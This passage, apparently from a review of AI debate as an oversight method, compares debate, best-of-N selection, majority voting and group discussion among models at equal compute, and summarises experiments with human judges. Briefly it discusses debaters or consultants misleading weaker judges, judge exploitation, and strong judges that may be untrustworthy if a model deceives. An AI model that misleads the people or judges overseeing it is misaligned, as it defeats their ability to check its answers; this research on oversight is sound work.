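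$$n^* = e^{g^2/2}, \qquad g = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

Here *c* stands for correct and *w* for wrong, and *g* is the difference in means divided by the difference in standard deviations. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, *g* is 2.5 and the wrong answers catch up at about 23 samples. A better judge that doubled the difference in means would raise that number to about 270,000.

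Yano and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule that needs no answer key. They fit two bell curves to the judge's scores and assume the one with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers. But that assumption fails on questions where the judge scores wrong answers higher, so an experimenter still needs some questions with known answers.

### Debate as the scorer in a best-of-N search

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N to compare a judge alone with a judge who also reads a debate. The group wanted to test debate cheaply before training models on it, so it measured how often the selected solution was correct rather than how often the judge's verdict was right.

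For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. It had to argue in every critique that the solution was wrong, and defend the solution in every rebuttal. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, read each solution with its critique and rebuttal and answered only "yes" or "no". The score was the probability it gave to "yes". Generating the text took about 52,500 calls to Sonnet and cost about $500 per question, while the judging cost about $3.

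The main experiment used 28 questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly more than 5% but at most 60% of the time. They came from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (proofs in the formal language Lean).

| Task set | Best-of-N with the judge alone | Adding a critique | Adding a rebuttal | Debate against extra thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Accuracy fell as the judge's scores rose | Better | Better again | Debate better |
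| ARC-AGI-1 | Accuracy rose by about 20 points | Better | Better again | Debate better |
| miniF2F | Signs of judge exploitation | Better | Worse | Extra thinking better |

The group also tried selecting the critique that lowered the judge's score most, as a trained critic would learn to do. This made no detectable difference to accuracy on any of the three task sets. A critic's skill may still matter, because the estimates became noisier as selection grew stronger and would have hidden small gains. Stronger selection helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, usually by favouring critics that computed a counterexample. The critics worked without private reasoning and often raised several false objections before reaching a real one, which may have made the judge distrust them.

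One of the published counterexamples contains a miscalculation. The task was to find how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a branching network. A wrong program used a formula that gives 6 for a centre with two neighbours. The weak critique also gave 6, and the judge scored the program 0.59. The strong critique gave 4 as the right answer, and the score fell to 0. The right answer is 5, since the first step reaches one neighbour and reaching the other takes four more on average. The judge reached the correct verdict because of a wrong calculation, so a persuasive critique may not be reliable.

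The general pattern held when Arcadia Alignment repeated the experiment with 30 questions drawn at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 got right only some of the time, and with other debaters and judges.

### What the extra thinking tokens did not match

The last column of the table comes from a control for length, in which Sonnet 4.6 wrote new solutions with a thinking budget as long as the longest transcript of a solution, critique and rebuttal. On LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, this rules out the explanation that any extra text of that length would have helped as much. But the control matches the length of only one transcript, while each solution's score in the debate arms was an average over many.

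The following table shows what choosing among ten solutions would take. The costs are rough because they assume every debater call costs the same, about 0.95 cents.

| Basis of each solution's score | Debater calls | Judge readings | Debater cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 10 | 10 | $0.10 |
| One critique | 20 | 10 | $0.19 |
| 50 critiques, as published | 510 | 500 | $4.85 |
| 50 critiques with 20 rebuttals each, as published | 10,510 | 10,000 | $100 |

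Even if extra thinking quadrupled the cost of a solution, ten solutions would cost about 40 cents. The published debate arms would then cost about 12 and 250 times as much as the control. The group built the large tree to reduce noise in its measurements, and nobody would deploy it. But a team that used one critique per solution could not count on reaching the published accuracy. According to a follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post, most of the benefit of the additional critiques and rebuttals comes from averaging, and very little from selecting the harshest, except in the LiveCodeBench debates with rebuttals.

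The judge alone could not have gained from this averaging, because a judge that answers in one word gives the same probability each time it reads the same text. In a separate test on LiveCodeBench, the group let the judge reason first and sampled it eight times per transcript. This improved the results of the judge alone, but critiques and rebuttals still added more. This judge is closer to a fair baseline, though eight judgments from the weaker model are much less than 50 critiques from Sonnet 4.6.

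A fair rival would use the protocol's whole budget for more samples and a stronger or repeated judge. Here, Sonnet 4.6 could have checked each solution 50 times itself, with its average verdict as the score. That would show whether the critiques helped because they were part of an argument or because a stronger model had examined the solution. For the Lean proofs, the obvious judge is Lean's proof checker, which rejects every invalid proof and uses almost no compute.

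### Other comparisons at equal compute

In *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), the cost of judging reverses the result. A model wrote *S* solutions and checked each one *V* times, and each check was *λ* times as long as a solution. The total cost, measured in solutions, is

$$C = S(1+\lambda V)$$

If each solution gets 32 checks, each twice as long as the solution, one checked solution takes as much compute as 65 unchecked ones. Best-of-N with these checks beat majority voting when both had the same number of solutions, but voting did better when both had the same small amount of compute. On one set of mathematics problems, best-of-N needed eight times as much compute to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. Best-of-N helped most on hard problems, where the most common answer is more likely to be wrong.

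In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weak model criticise a strong model's answer, which the strong model then revised. They report that this beats drawing more answers, but they count each chain of answer, critique and revision as one unit of budget, even though a chain takes two calls to the strong model and a plain answer takes one. The next table compares their results at equal numbers of strong-model calls, without counting calls to the weak critic. Each cell gives the percentage of questions with at least one correct final answer, first for plain sampling and then for critique and revision.

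| Strong-model calls | GPQA, science | IFEval, following instructions | AIME, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62, 52 | 68, 72 | 82, 75 |
| 4 | 75, 67 | 72, 80 | 82, 82 |
| 8 | 81, 77 | 76, 85 | 83, 82 |
| 16 | 84, 86 | 78, 88 | 87, 85 |

The critic still helps with instruction following at every budget. It beats plain sampling on science only at the largest budget, and never on mathematics. These figures also assume a perfect selector, since a method gets credit if any of its final answers is correct. This makes the GPQA column hard to interpret, because each question has four options and 16 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time. A method can score well on this measure just by producing more varied answers.

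*RedDebate* (2025) used a similarly generous measure for best-of-N in a study of unsafe replies, counting a prompt as safe if any of the N replies was safe. It attributes debate's advantage to models correcting each other, and reports that longer self-criticism did not produce the same gains. Neither rival had a separate judge to select the safest reply, so the comparison leaves out the strongest form of best-of-N.

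In *RTLC* (2026), models judged pairs of answers. Together, a more structured prompt and several sampled judgments added 13.1 points, and the final critic then added only 0.9.

### Setting the budget of a best-of-N arm

The budget *B* should equal everything the protocol spends on a question, including its judge. If an answer costs *c*, one check costs *v* and the judge checks each answer *k* times, the number of samples is

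$$N = \left\lfloor \frac{B}{c + kv} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose a debate costs 60 cents and an answer costs 3 cents. The weak judge from the worked case costs 2 cents per check. A stronger judge, which accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, costs 9 cents. The model is again right half the time.

| How the best-of-N arm spends 60 cents | Samples | Success |
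|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, one check | 12 | 75.0% |
| Weak judge, three checks with the same errors each time | 6 | 74.7% |
| Weak judge, three checks with independent errors | 6 | 81.5% |
| Strong judge, one check | 5 | 87.2% |

A debate that was right 80% of the time would beat the first arm by five points and lose to the last by seven. On a budget of only 15 cents, however, the strong judge could check one answer, while the weak judge could choose among three and be right 70.2% of the time. The experimenter therefore has to choose how to split the money between answers and judging separately for each budget.

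General rules are a poor guide to that choice. For their generated checks, Singhi and colleagues found that with ten times the budget, it was best to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and run 2.5 times as many checks of each. Iyengar tested an adaptation of that rule and several simpler ones, such as always using the strongest model, and each lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Choosing the split from a small pilot with known answers came within 0.8 points of the best possible choice in every setting. The pilot questions must not appear in the final trial, and the cost of the pilot should be included in the fixed costs, *F*. If the experimenter also tunes the debate's prompts, both methods should get the same number of pilot questions.

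The budget must include the text the judge reads. Mirzaei first counted only the tokens models wrote. But a judge that compares eight full solutions has to read them all, and best-of-N used 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens for every output token. Counting input tokens as well increased best-of-N's deficit against voting by up to 2.7 points in the smaller models.

Best-of-N can also stop early. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic*, an agent that stopped once the critic's score passed a threshold needed 1.35 attempts on average instead of eight, and still beat random selection by 17.7 points. An experimenter can use such savings on harder questions in the best-of-N arm, provided that the same is allowed in the debate arm.

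If the aim is to supervise a model that might deceive, a strong judge may not be trustworthy, especially if it is a copy of the model that wrote the answers. The trial should then have two best-of-N arms, one using the protocol's own judge and the other using the strongest model found anywhere in the protocol, including as a critic. If the protocol beat only the first arm, that would show it helps a weak judge, but a team that already trusts the stronger model would do better to use that model directly.

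When the judge is a person, the best-of-N arm should also get as many human minutes as the protocol it is compared with. Fifteen minutes might be enough to check one long answer but not eight, so a model can score all the answers and the person can examine only the top one or two.

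## Group discussion between models against majority voting

In a group discussion, several models of similar ability answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. After two or three rounds, the group usually votes on the final answer. Papers call this multi-agent debate, but it differs from debate before a judge because the models aren't assigned sides to defend and no weaker judge decides who is right.

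Researchers have retested group discussion at equal budgets more often than any other kind of debate. Its early gains shrank in these retests, which also revealed costs that are easy to overlook.

In 2023, Yilun Du and colleagues reported that copies of ChatGPT reasoned better after reading each other's answers. They compared a discussion among three agents with a vote over three answers, although the agents wrote more than three answers in total. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated the experiment with the same prompts on all 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set, instead of 100. They also compared the discussion with a vote over the same number of answers.

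| Answers generated | Majority vote | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Two rounds of discussion beat a vote over three answers by half a point, but lost to a vote over nine by 5.2 points.

### Small models against nine samples

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng published a much broader test, *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, in September 2026, using 23 models that anyone can download. They chose mostly small models because a model that already gets nearly everything right leaves little for discussion to improve. Three copies of a model discussed each question for three rounds, producing nine answers in total, and this was compared with a majority vote over nine independent answers.

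| Questions | One agent | Discussion | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Discussion scored 3.3, 6.6 and 5.7 points higher than one agent on the three sets. It was level with majority voting with nine votes on the first two sets and significantly worse on the third.

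During discussion, agents changed wrong answers to right ones about twice as often as the reverse, mostly after first seeing the others' answers. In a separate test with mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed flat through five rounds. But majority voting over the same number of independent answers was at least as accurate as discussion.

### Equal calls, equal output and equal totals

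Discussion and majority voting each made nine calls in that experiment, and discussion generated only 1.06 times as many tokens as voting. But it used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long. Agents reread their peers' answers in every round, so discussion had roughly ten times as much input.

Equal calls, equal generated tokens and equal total tokens are therefore three different controls. The next table shows an estimate of how many samples the majority vote could have drawn under each of these controls and under equal spending, assuming every sample cost the same.

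| What the experimenter holds equal | Samples for the vote |
|---|---|
| Calls | 9 |
| Generated tokens | 9 or 10 |
| All tokens | About 31 |
| Money, if output costs three times as much as input | About 18 |

Ferreira and colleagues gave each method the same number of model calls, which left majority voting with the smallest budget in the table. With nine samples, voting still tied with or beat group discussion. More samples might have added little, because a model tends to repeat its errors.

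The controls can also differ in the opposite direction. On GPQA's science questions, discussion was right 54.3% of the time and the vote 54.9%, a difference within the margin of error, but discussion typically generated only 0.6 times as many tokens because agents in later rounds started from their peers' answers and finished sooner. Counting only output would overstate this saving, since the input for a single third-round answer exceeded 100,000 tokens with three agents that reasoned at length.

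Ferreira and colleagues also found two faults in their set-up that matching the number of calls had hidden. First, some transcripts outgrew the context window (the most text a model can handle at once), and the agents returned empty answers that counted as wrong. Discussion appeared to be 1.84 points worse than voting, but the difference fell to 0.06 points after the researchers enlarged the window. Second, the software limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 thinking tokens on GPQA instead of 40,960. This favoured discussion, because independent samples often ran out of tokens partway through, while agents in discussion could build on what others had finished. After the limit was corrected, discussion went from 3.2 points ahead of voting to 0.6 points behind, though neither difference was significant.

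### Revising alone

A team can also use its calls to have each agent revise its own answer. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared this with discussion in teams of ten copies of a small model. With both methods, every agent answered once and revised twice, and then the team voted. The only difference was that agents in discussion also read their nine peers' answers and short explanations.

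Discussion scored lower than majority voting in all six model-test pairings, although neither difference for Llama-3.1-8B was significant. It also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens in total. Five of the deficits were between 1.7 and 6.0 points. The sixth, 27.6 points for Ministral-3-8B on mathematics, may be mostly an artefact of the 350-token limit on answers. The same limit had made most of Ministral's discussion answers unreadable on the other test, so the researchers raised it there.

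Agents tended to adopt the majority's answer. On hard science and logic questions, discussion raised agreement among copies of Qwen2.5-7B from 81.7% to 90.1%. The team's accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 66.7% for agents revising alone, although at least one of the ten agents in discussion still had the right answer 74.3% of the time. When agents copy each other, their errors become more alike, which makes majority voting less reliable.

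It is also unclear how much the agents learned from their peers' reasoning. In another control, they read explanations of unrelated problems. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher with these explanations (63.2%) than with relevant ones (58.8%).

### Gains and losses question by question

Two methods with similar averages may succeed on different questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compared a vote over three answers with a discussion between two agents that ended in a moderator's verdict, using 300 MuSiQue questions that require combining facts from several passages.

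With Llama 3.1 8B, discussion corrected 47 of the majority vote's wrong answers and changed 37 of its right answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of about three points. With Ministral 3 8B, it corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 33 right ones to wrong.

Llama's gain did not come at equal cost, even though both methods could generate up to 960 tokens per question. The vote typically used 26 tokens and discussion 518. Including input, a discussion cost 2.4 times as much as the majority vote, so the same money would have bought seven votes instead of three.

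The results suggest that a team could vote first and hold a discussion only when all three answers differ. On the 74 questions where Llama's three votes all differed, discussion corrected 16 answers and spoiled two, but on the rest it corrected 31 and spoiled 35. Discussing only those 74 questions would have been right 45.0% of the time overall, against 43.7% for always discussing, at about half the cost. The accuracy difference was not significant, and Hu and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative of drawing more votes on the same 74 questions.

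### When reading uses up room to think

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, offer a theory of when discussion should lose. It assumes that reading and thinking share a fixed window of *W* tokens. If the question takes *q* tokens, fixed instructions take *c* and each peer's message takes *m*, an agent in a group of *n* has

$$g = W - q - c - (n-1)m$$

tokens left for thinking. An independent voter reads no messages, so it has *g*₀ = *W* − *q* − *c*. Let *p* be the agent's accuracy with unlimited room to think, and φ(*g*) the share of that accuracy it reaches with *g* tokens. If reading the others raises *p* by Δ, discussion can win only when

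$$\Delta\,\varphi(g) > p\,[\varphi(g_0) - \varphi(g)]$$

The left side is what an agent gains from its peers, and the right side is what it loses by having less room to think.

Suppose the window is 2,500 tokens, the question and instructions take 400, and each of four peers' messages takes 300. A voter has 2,100 tokens for thinking, while an agent in discussion has 900. Suppose also that either could reach 80% accuracy with enough room, and that the voter reaches 98% of that and the agent in discussion 90%. To be more accurate than the voter, the agent in discussion needs reading the others' messages to raise its best accuracy by more than 7.1 points. In a window of 10,000 tokens, both would probably have all the room they need, and a very small gain would be enough.

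One study tested five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on four sets of questions. With the same context window and group size, majority voting matched or beat group discussion in 93% of 980 settings, though many of the differences were small. Voting was significantly better in 57% of settings and discussion in 0.5%. With a window of 1,200 tokens, voting led by 42 points, or by 13.7 points after excluding settings where agents had almost no room left. The lead fell below one point at 6,000 tokens.

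The theory therefore explains a large loss in small context windows but predicts almost no loss in large ones. It also assumes that all agents are equally able and that their errors are equally correlated. If agents can read their input without losing room to reason, the penalty disappears, although the input still adds to the cost. Long reasoning can fill even a large window. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, three agents could fill 131,072 tokens by the third round.

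### When exchange could beat repetition

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts two theories of discussion. In one, each agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it hears from, and discussion does not change expected accuracy. In the other, discussion can beat the initial vote under certain conditions. This requires agents to recognise a right answer when they see one, not just count how many others gave it.

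Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, break the gain over a vote into three parts:

$$G = HR + AI - VL$$

*V* is the share of questions that the majority vote gets right, *H* is the share where only a minority of models has the right answer, and *A* is the share where no model has it. Discussion leads the group to the right answer on a fraction *R* of the minority questions and a fraction *I* of the questions no model had right, but to a wrong answer on a fraction *L* of the questions the vote had right.

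If the majority vote is right on 70% of questions, only a minority of models is right on 15%, and no model is right on the remaining 15%, then a discussion that recovers 40% of the minority answers and finds 5% of the missing ones gains 6.75 percentage points. The discussion is still more accurate than the vote if it changes 8% of the vote's right answers to wrong ones, which loses 5.6 points, but not if it changes 10%, which loses 7.

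With Qwen3-4B, Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary discussion averaged 74.8% accuracy over eight sets of questions, against 71.6% for a majority vote over 20 answers. This is weak evidence of a general advantage, because 2.5 points of the 3.2-point gap came from one set of 60 questions on morality, where discussion scored 50% and voting 30%.

*MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025) also found that discussion outperformed voting. GPT-4o inferred attributes of 1,610 products, such as neckline or shape, from a picture and a short text. Two agents discussing over five rounds scored 87.9%, while a majority vote over ten answers scored 86.7%. Both methods made ten calls, but the agents in the discussion also had to read its growing transcript.

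However, the 87.9% matches the result of picking the best number of rounds, from two to five, separately for each product category. A separate table in the paper gives 86.8% for five rounds, so the lead at ten calls is about 0.1 points, or two products. Two rounds did better, at 87.4% with four calls. That would be a real saving in calls if the result held on new products, but the researchers identified two rounds as the best number from the same test.

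Mixing different models seems likely to make agents' errors less alike. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's discussion with a vote over nine answers from the same three models. Discussion scored 1.04 points lower on average, and 0.93 lower on a second set of questions. Mixed teams often did much better than their best member alone, but voting achieved this without the models exchanging anything. Discussion scored 0.44 points higher than voting in teams made up only of the strongest models, so the average result may not hold for stronger models. There is little sign of a large reversal, though. With a 32-billion-parameter model, *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) found voting and discussion about equal on three sets of questions.

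The case for discussion is strongest when agents have different information. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared groups that discussed with independent agents that generated as many tokens. When all agents saw the same material, none of the existing discussion methods they tested beat majority voting. When they split the necessary facts among agents, groups that shared their facts beat a perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever any independent agent gives one. With a 27-billion-parameter model, the margin was about a third. Voting could not match this, because an agent without the other facts can rarely work out the answer.

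That comparison counts only generated tokens, so it leaves out the tokens that models in a group process when they read each other's messages. As with Kenton and colleagues' information-gap tasks, it is simpler to show all the information to one model when nothing prevents it.

### What carries over to judged debate

These experiments measure whether models improve their own answers. They don't test whether a weaker judge reaches a trustworthy verdict on a stronger system, so judged debate could still be worth its cost even if discussion never beat voting.

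Conformity hurts group discussion but is less of a problem in judged debate, where a debater assigned to one side is supposed to keep arguing for it rather than give in to a wrong majority. The greater risk in debate is that the judge believes the wrong side, which experiments that end in a vote do not measure.

The difference between the three token controls applies directly to debate, because debaters and judges also reread transcripts. The small benefit from later rounds is consistent with Elasky and colleagues' finding that a single critique did about as well as a full debate.

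The results apply most closely to panels of model judges in which several copies of a model read a debate, discuss it and then vote on a verdict. Unless each judge has seen different evidence, independent verdicts are the default, since they cost less, and discussion is justified only if it outperforms a vote of equal cost.

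## Experiments in which people judge debates

Experiments with human judges are smaller than those with model judges, and most test only whether debate makes people more accurate. Several also record time, pay and what the judges could see, which is enough to estimate some of the costs.

The early experiments all used QuALITY, mostly with science fiction stories of about 5,000 words.

### Judges who had the text

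Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer in at most 500 characters and to select up to three short quotations as evidence. Each side made one argument, with no rebuttal. Then 194 crowd workers chose between the two answers. Each could see the whole story for 90 seconds. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the quotations and the arguments as well.

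Judges with only the story were right on 62.5% to 70.2% of questions, depending on how the researchers chose the wrong answer. Judges who also had quotations were right on 72.3% to 74.0%, and those who had both quotations and arguments were right on 67.7% to 71.7%. The quotations helped, but adding arguments brought no further improvement. Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a survey said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

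Judges earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a right answer, or about $16.40 an hour at 65% accuracy. At 70% accuracy, a verdict therefore cost about 43 cents. The pair of arguments for each question, with their quotations, cost about $3.58, since writers earned an average of $25.43 per story for about 14 arguments. These writers stood in for AI systems that would work more cheaply. Still, the total labour behind the verdicts differed greatly between the three groups, even though the judges all had equal time.

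A single argument on each side leaves out the exchange that debate is supposed to rely on. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added counter-arguments and allowed up to five minutes per verdict. They kept the best 16 of the 32 freelance judges they tried out. All the judges had the story and the quotations, and could abstain. Judges earned a 60-cent bonus for a confident right answer and lost 60 cents for a confident wrong one.

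With arguments and counter-arguments, judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% without them. The difference was not significant. Arguments also made no significant difference when the researchers changed the bonuses to encourage abstaining.

Of the experiments with human judges, these two come closest to an equal-budget test of debate against people working without it, at least in judge time. But the debates were short, and the judges could not question the debaters.

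### Judges who did not have the text

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Michael and colleagues, changed both conditions. Nineteen people at New York University, most of them from its debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judges never saw the story, only the passages that debaters quoted. They could ask questions, take as long as they liked and decide when to stop. They received hourly pay whatever their results, and competed on a leaderboard for the best average score:

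$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the right answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. The second term slightly lowers the score for each extra round. A judge who reached 90% confidence in the right answer after two extra rounds scored −0.25, while one who gave it 50% without asking for any scored −1.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of assigned consultancies (p = 0.04). The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so the average consultancy judge would have scored better by saying 50% at the start.

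Michael and colleagues gave a consultant twice a debater's text allowance, so the total limit per round was the same in both protocols. They report that debates were 68% as long as consultancies. That figure matches the ratio of average rounds, 2.7 to 4.0, but debaters used more of their allowance in each round. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the average characters per round gives about 3,560 characters for a debate and 4,020 for a consultancy. By this estimate, judges had only about 11% less to read in a debate, although with fewer rounds they also spent less time writing questions and waiting for answers. A debate also needed two experts who had read the story, while a consultancy needed one.

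When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the advantage disappeared, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got a different result by making the models more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo wrote at least 16 drafts of each speech, and a model that could not see the story picked the most convincing draft. The researchers trained 30 judges and kept 21, based on how often they agreed with each other and how well they explained their verdicts.

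The main test had 47 questions and 953 verdicts. Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of assigned consultancies. On a separate set of 24 questions with no transcript to read, they were right about 60% of the time. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy, so a team could skip the questioning to save labour.

Khan and colleagues limited both debate and consultancy transcripts to 900 words, so judges had roughly the same amount to read. Inference was less equal, because a debate had six speeches and a consultancy had three, so the debaters had to process the story about twice as often as the consultant.

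More inference would not necessarily have made the consultant a stronger baseline, because a consultant arguing for the wrong answer can use extra drafts to mislead the judge more effectively. In tests with model judges, selecting from more drafts lowered accuracy in consultancy and raised it in debate. A team would do better to use that inference to find the right answer, for example through best-of-N sampling, but the human trial had no such baseline.

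### How hiding the text weakens the unaided rival

Debate did not help judges who could read the story, but in later experiments it helped judges who could not. Michael and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the difference, including longer debates, judges' questions and the hidden text. Later evidence makes the hidden text the most likely of these. Judges' questions made no difference in the trial by Khan and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues found that cutting debates from three rounds to one did not significantly worsen the performance of model judges. But none of these trials with human judges varied only the judges' access to the text.

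Judges without the story can do little better than guess, and their 60% accuracy is consistent with that. In the QuALITY study, people who read the story with no time limit were right 89% of the time. Khan and colleagues treat 89% as a minimum for their own questions, because they kept only those that every untimed reader had answered correctly. Debate therefore brought judges close to the accuracy of people who had read the story.

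A judge who has the story for as long as the other judges spend on a debate would be a fairer baseline than a judge who has to guess. The 21 judges and the candidates who dropped out spent over 1,000 hours on 6,476 verdicts, or at least 9.3 minutes per verdict. At 240 words a minute, a person could read about 2,200 words in that time, less than half of a typical story, and would have to skim or search the rest.

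If such a judge were right 75% of the time, debate, with 88% accuracy, would be a better use of those minutes. If the judge were right 90% of the time, debate would be worth using only where the judge could not see the source. A third group could have both the story and the debate for the same 9.3 minutes, which would show whether arguments help people who can check them. The two experiments by Parrish and colleagues suggest that arguments may not help, though their judges had less time and their debates were shorter.

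The choice of questions would affect this comparison. Both experiments with a hidden text used questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story. This is a reasonable way to imitate work that takes too long to check, but it selects questions on which hurried readers do badly. Experimenters who add a group with limited reading time should therefore include some ordinary questions and report those results separately.

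Another missing baseline, which would need even fewer resources, is a page of quotations chosen by both sides. In Khan and colleagues' study, a model judge was more accurate when it saw only the debaters' quotations than when it also read their arguments. Human judges seem to rely on quotations too, since 81% of those who answered a survey said they mostly relied on them. Together with the 90-second experiment, these results suggest testing debate against such a page.

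### Claims on which judges already have views

People often have opinions about the questions they would want an AI system to answer, though not about an obscure story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judges with differing prior beliefs. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy for both human judges and every type of model judge in the study.

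The results also bear on whether a cheap model judge can replace a person. Models that role-played a person with particular characteristics were more accurate than the human judges. Using a model without such a role would also save labour, but it agreed with human judges on only 67.9% of debate verdicts and 52.2% of consultancy verdicts.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger trial with 507 people from the recruitment site Prolific. The trial covered ten scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. For each subject, the researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people who held a true general belief about it and people who held a false one. Each person chose between two specific claims, read one debate or took part in one consultancy, and chose again. Claude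 Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three rounds, in speeches of up to 100 words.

| Group | Right at first | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The 16-point gain in the debate group was significant (p = 0.028), while the change after consultancy was not. However, the debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group. With beliefs balanced in this way, about half of the first answers should be right, so the initial 41.3% may be partly due to chance, and some of the gain may be regression to the mean.

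The two discussion groups help to check this, because their members read the same kind of debate before discussing it. Their accuracy had risen by 11.0 and 3.8 points before the discussion. The percentages imply that the three groups had 92, 127 and 105 people. The average gain across all three was therefore about ten points, which is probably a better estimate of the effect of debate than 16.

The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than the evidence that debate improves on people's first answers. The final scores were 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, a difference of about nine points. With 92 people in one group and apparently 80 in the other, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +24 points.

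The trial also had no group that spent the same amount of time researching the claims alone. Participants gave their first answers before seeing any evidence, so those answers are no substitute. The missing group matters more here than in experiments with a hidden story, because these claims concern public facts. For example, one pair of claims differs on whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight, which someone could probably settle with a web search in a couple of minutes.

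Asking a weaker model would have been cheaper still. Without reading a debate, GPT-5.2 was right 84.8% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 92.9%. One call to either would have been much more accurate than the human judges on these questions, though those models might not be trustworthy on questions where a developer needs oversight.

The same models did not benefit from debate as consistently as people did. GPT-5.2 improved to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite significant. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models had less room to improve because they probably knew many of the facts already. Even so, a protocol that helps people may not help a cheaper model judge.

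### What a panel of judges costs

Carro and colleagues also combined individual verdicts into group verdicts with a weighted vote that gave more confident judges more influence. Accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest figure for human judges in the study.

These group verdicts reuse verdicts from the debate group and the discussion groups. The percentages are consistent with 72 group verdicts, and the debate group and the all-human discussion group together had about 219 judges, so each group verdict probably took about three people. At 240 words a minute, one judge reads 600 words in 2.5 minutes, which costs $2.50 at $60 an hour. Just the reading for a group verdict would then cost $7.50.

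Most of the 19-point rise came from the debate. Individual judges in the same data were already right 61.3% of the time after reading the debate, so weighted voting added only about four points, and a plain majority vote about one. A sample of 72 verdicts is too small to establish that the four-point gain is real. If it is, paying $5 for the two extra judges is worthwhile when a wrong verdict costs more than $125.

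Discussion did not improve judges' accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% after groups of two to four talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. A session with three judges and a coordinator takes 12 to 40 person-minutes, or $12 to $40 at the same wage. As with the groups of models that revised their answers together, independent votes gave higher accuracy at lower cost.

Voting helped more in the reading experiment. Pooling up to six verdicts and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. At 9.3 minutes each, six verdicts take 56 minutes, longer than the 15 to 30 minutes one person ordinarily needs to read the whole story. Khan and colleagues could not tell whether pooling corrected judges' mistakes or made up for weak performances by the honest debater. If it mainly makes up for weak performances, a panel may need several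 debates on the same question, which would also multiply the inference cost.

A team could reduce the labour by adding judges only when the first is unsure. In debates without questions from the judge, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. If two more judges assessed the remaining 35%, the average would be 1.7 verdicts per question, or about 16 minutes instead of 56. An equal-budget trial could test how much accuracy this loses.

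### Judging time against reading time

Going by figures from Khan and colleagues, judging a debate takes 9.3 minutes and reading the story takes 15 to 30 minutes. At $60 an hour, judging costs roughly $9.30 and reading costs roughly $15 to $30.

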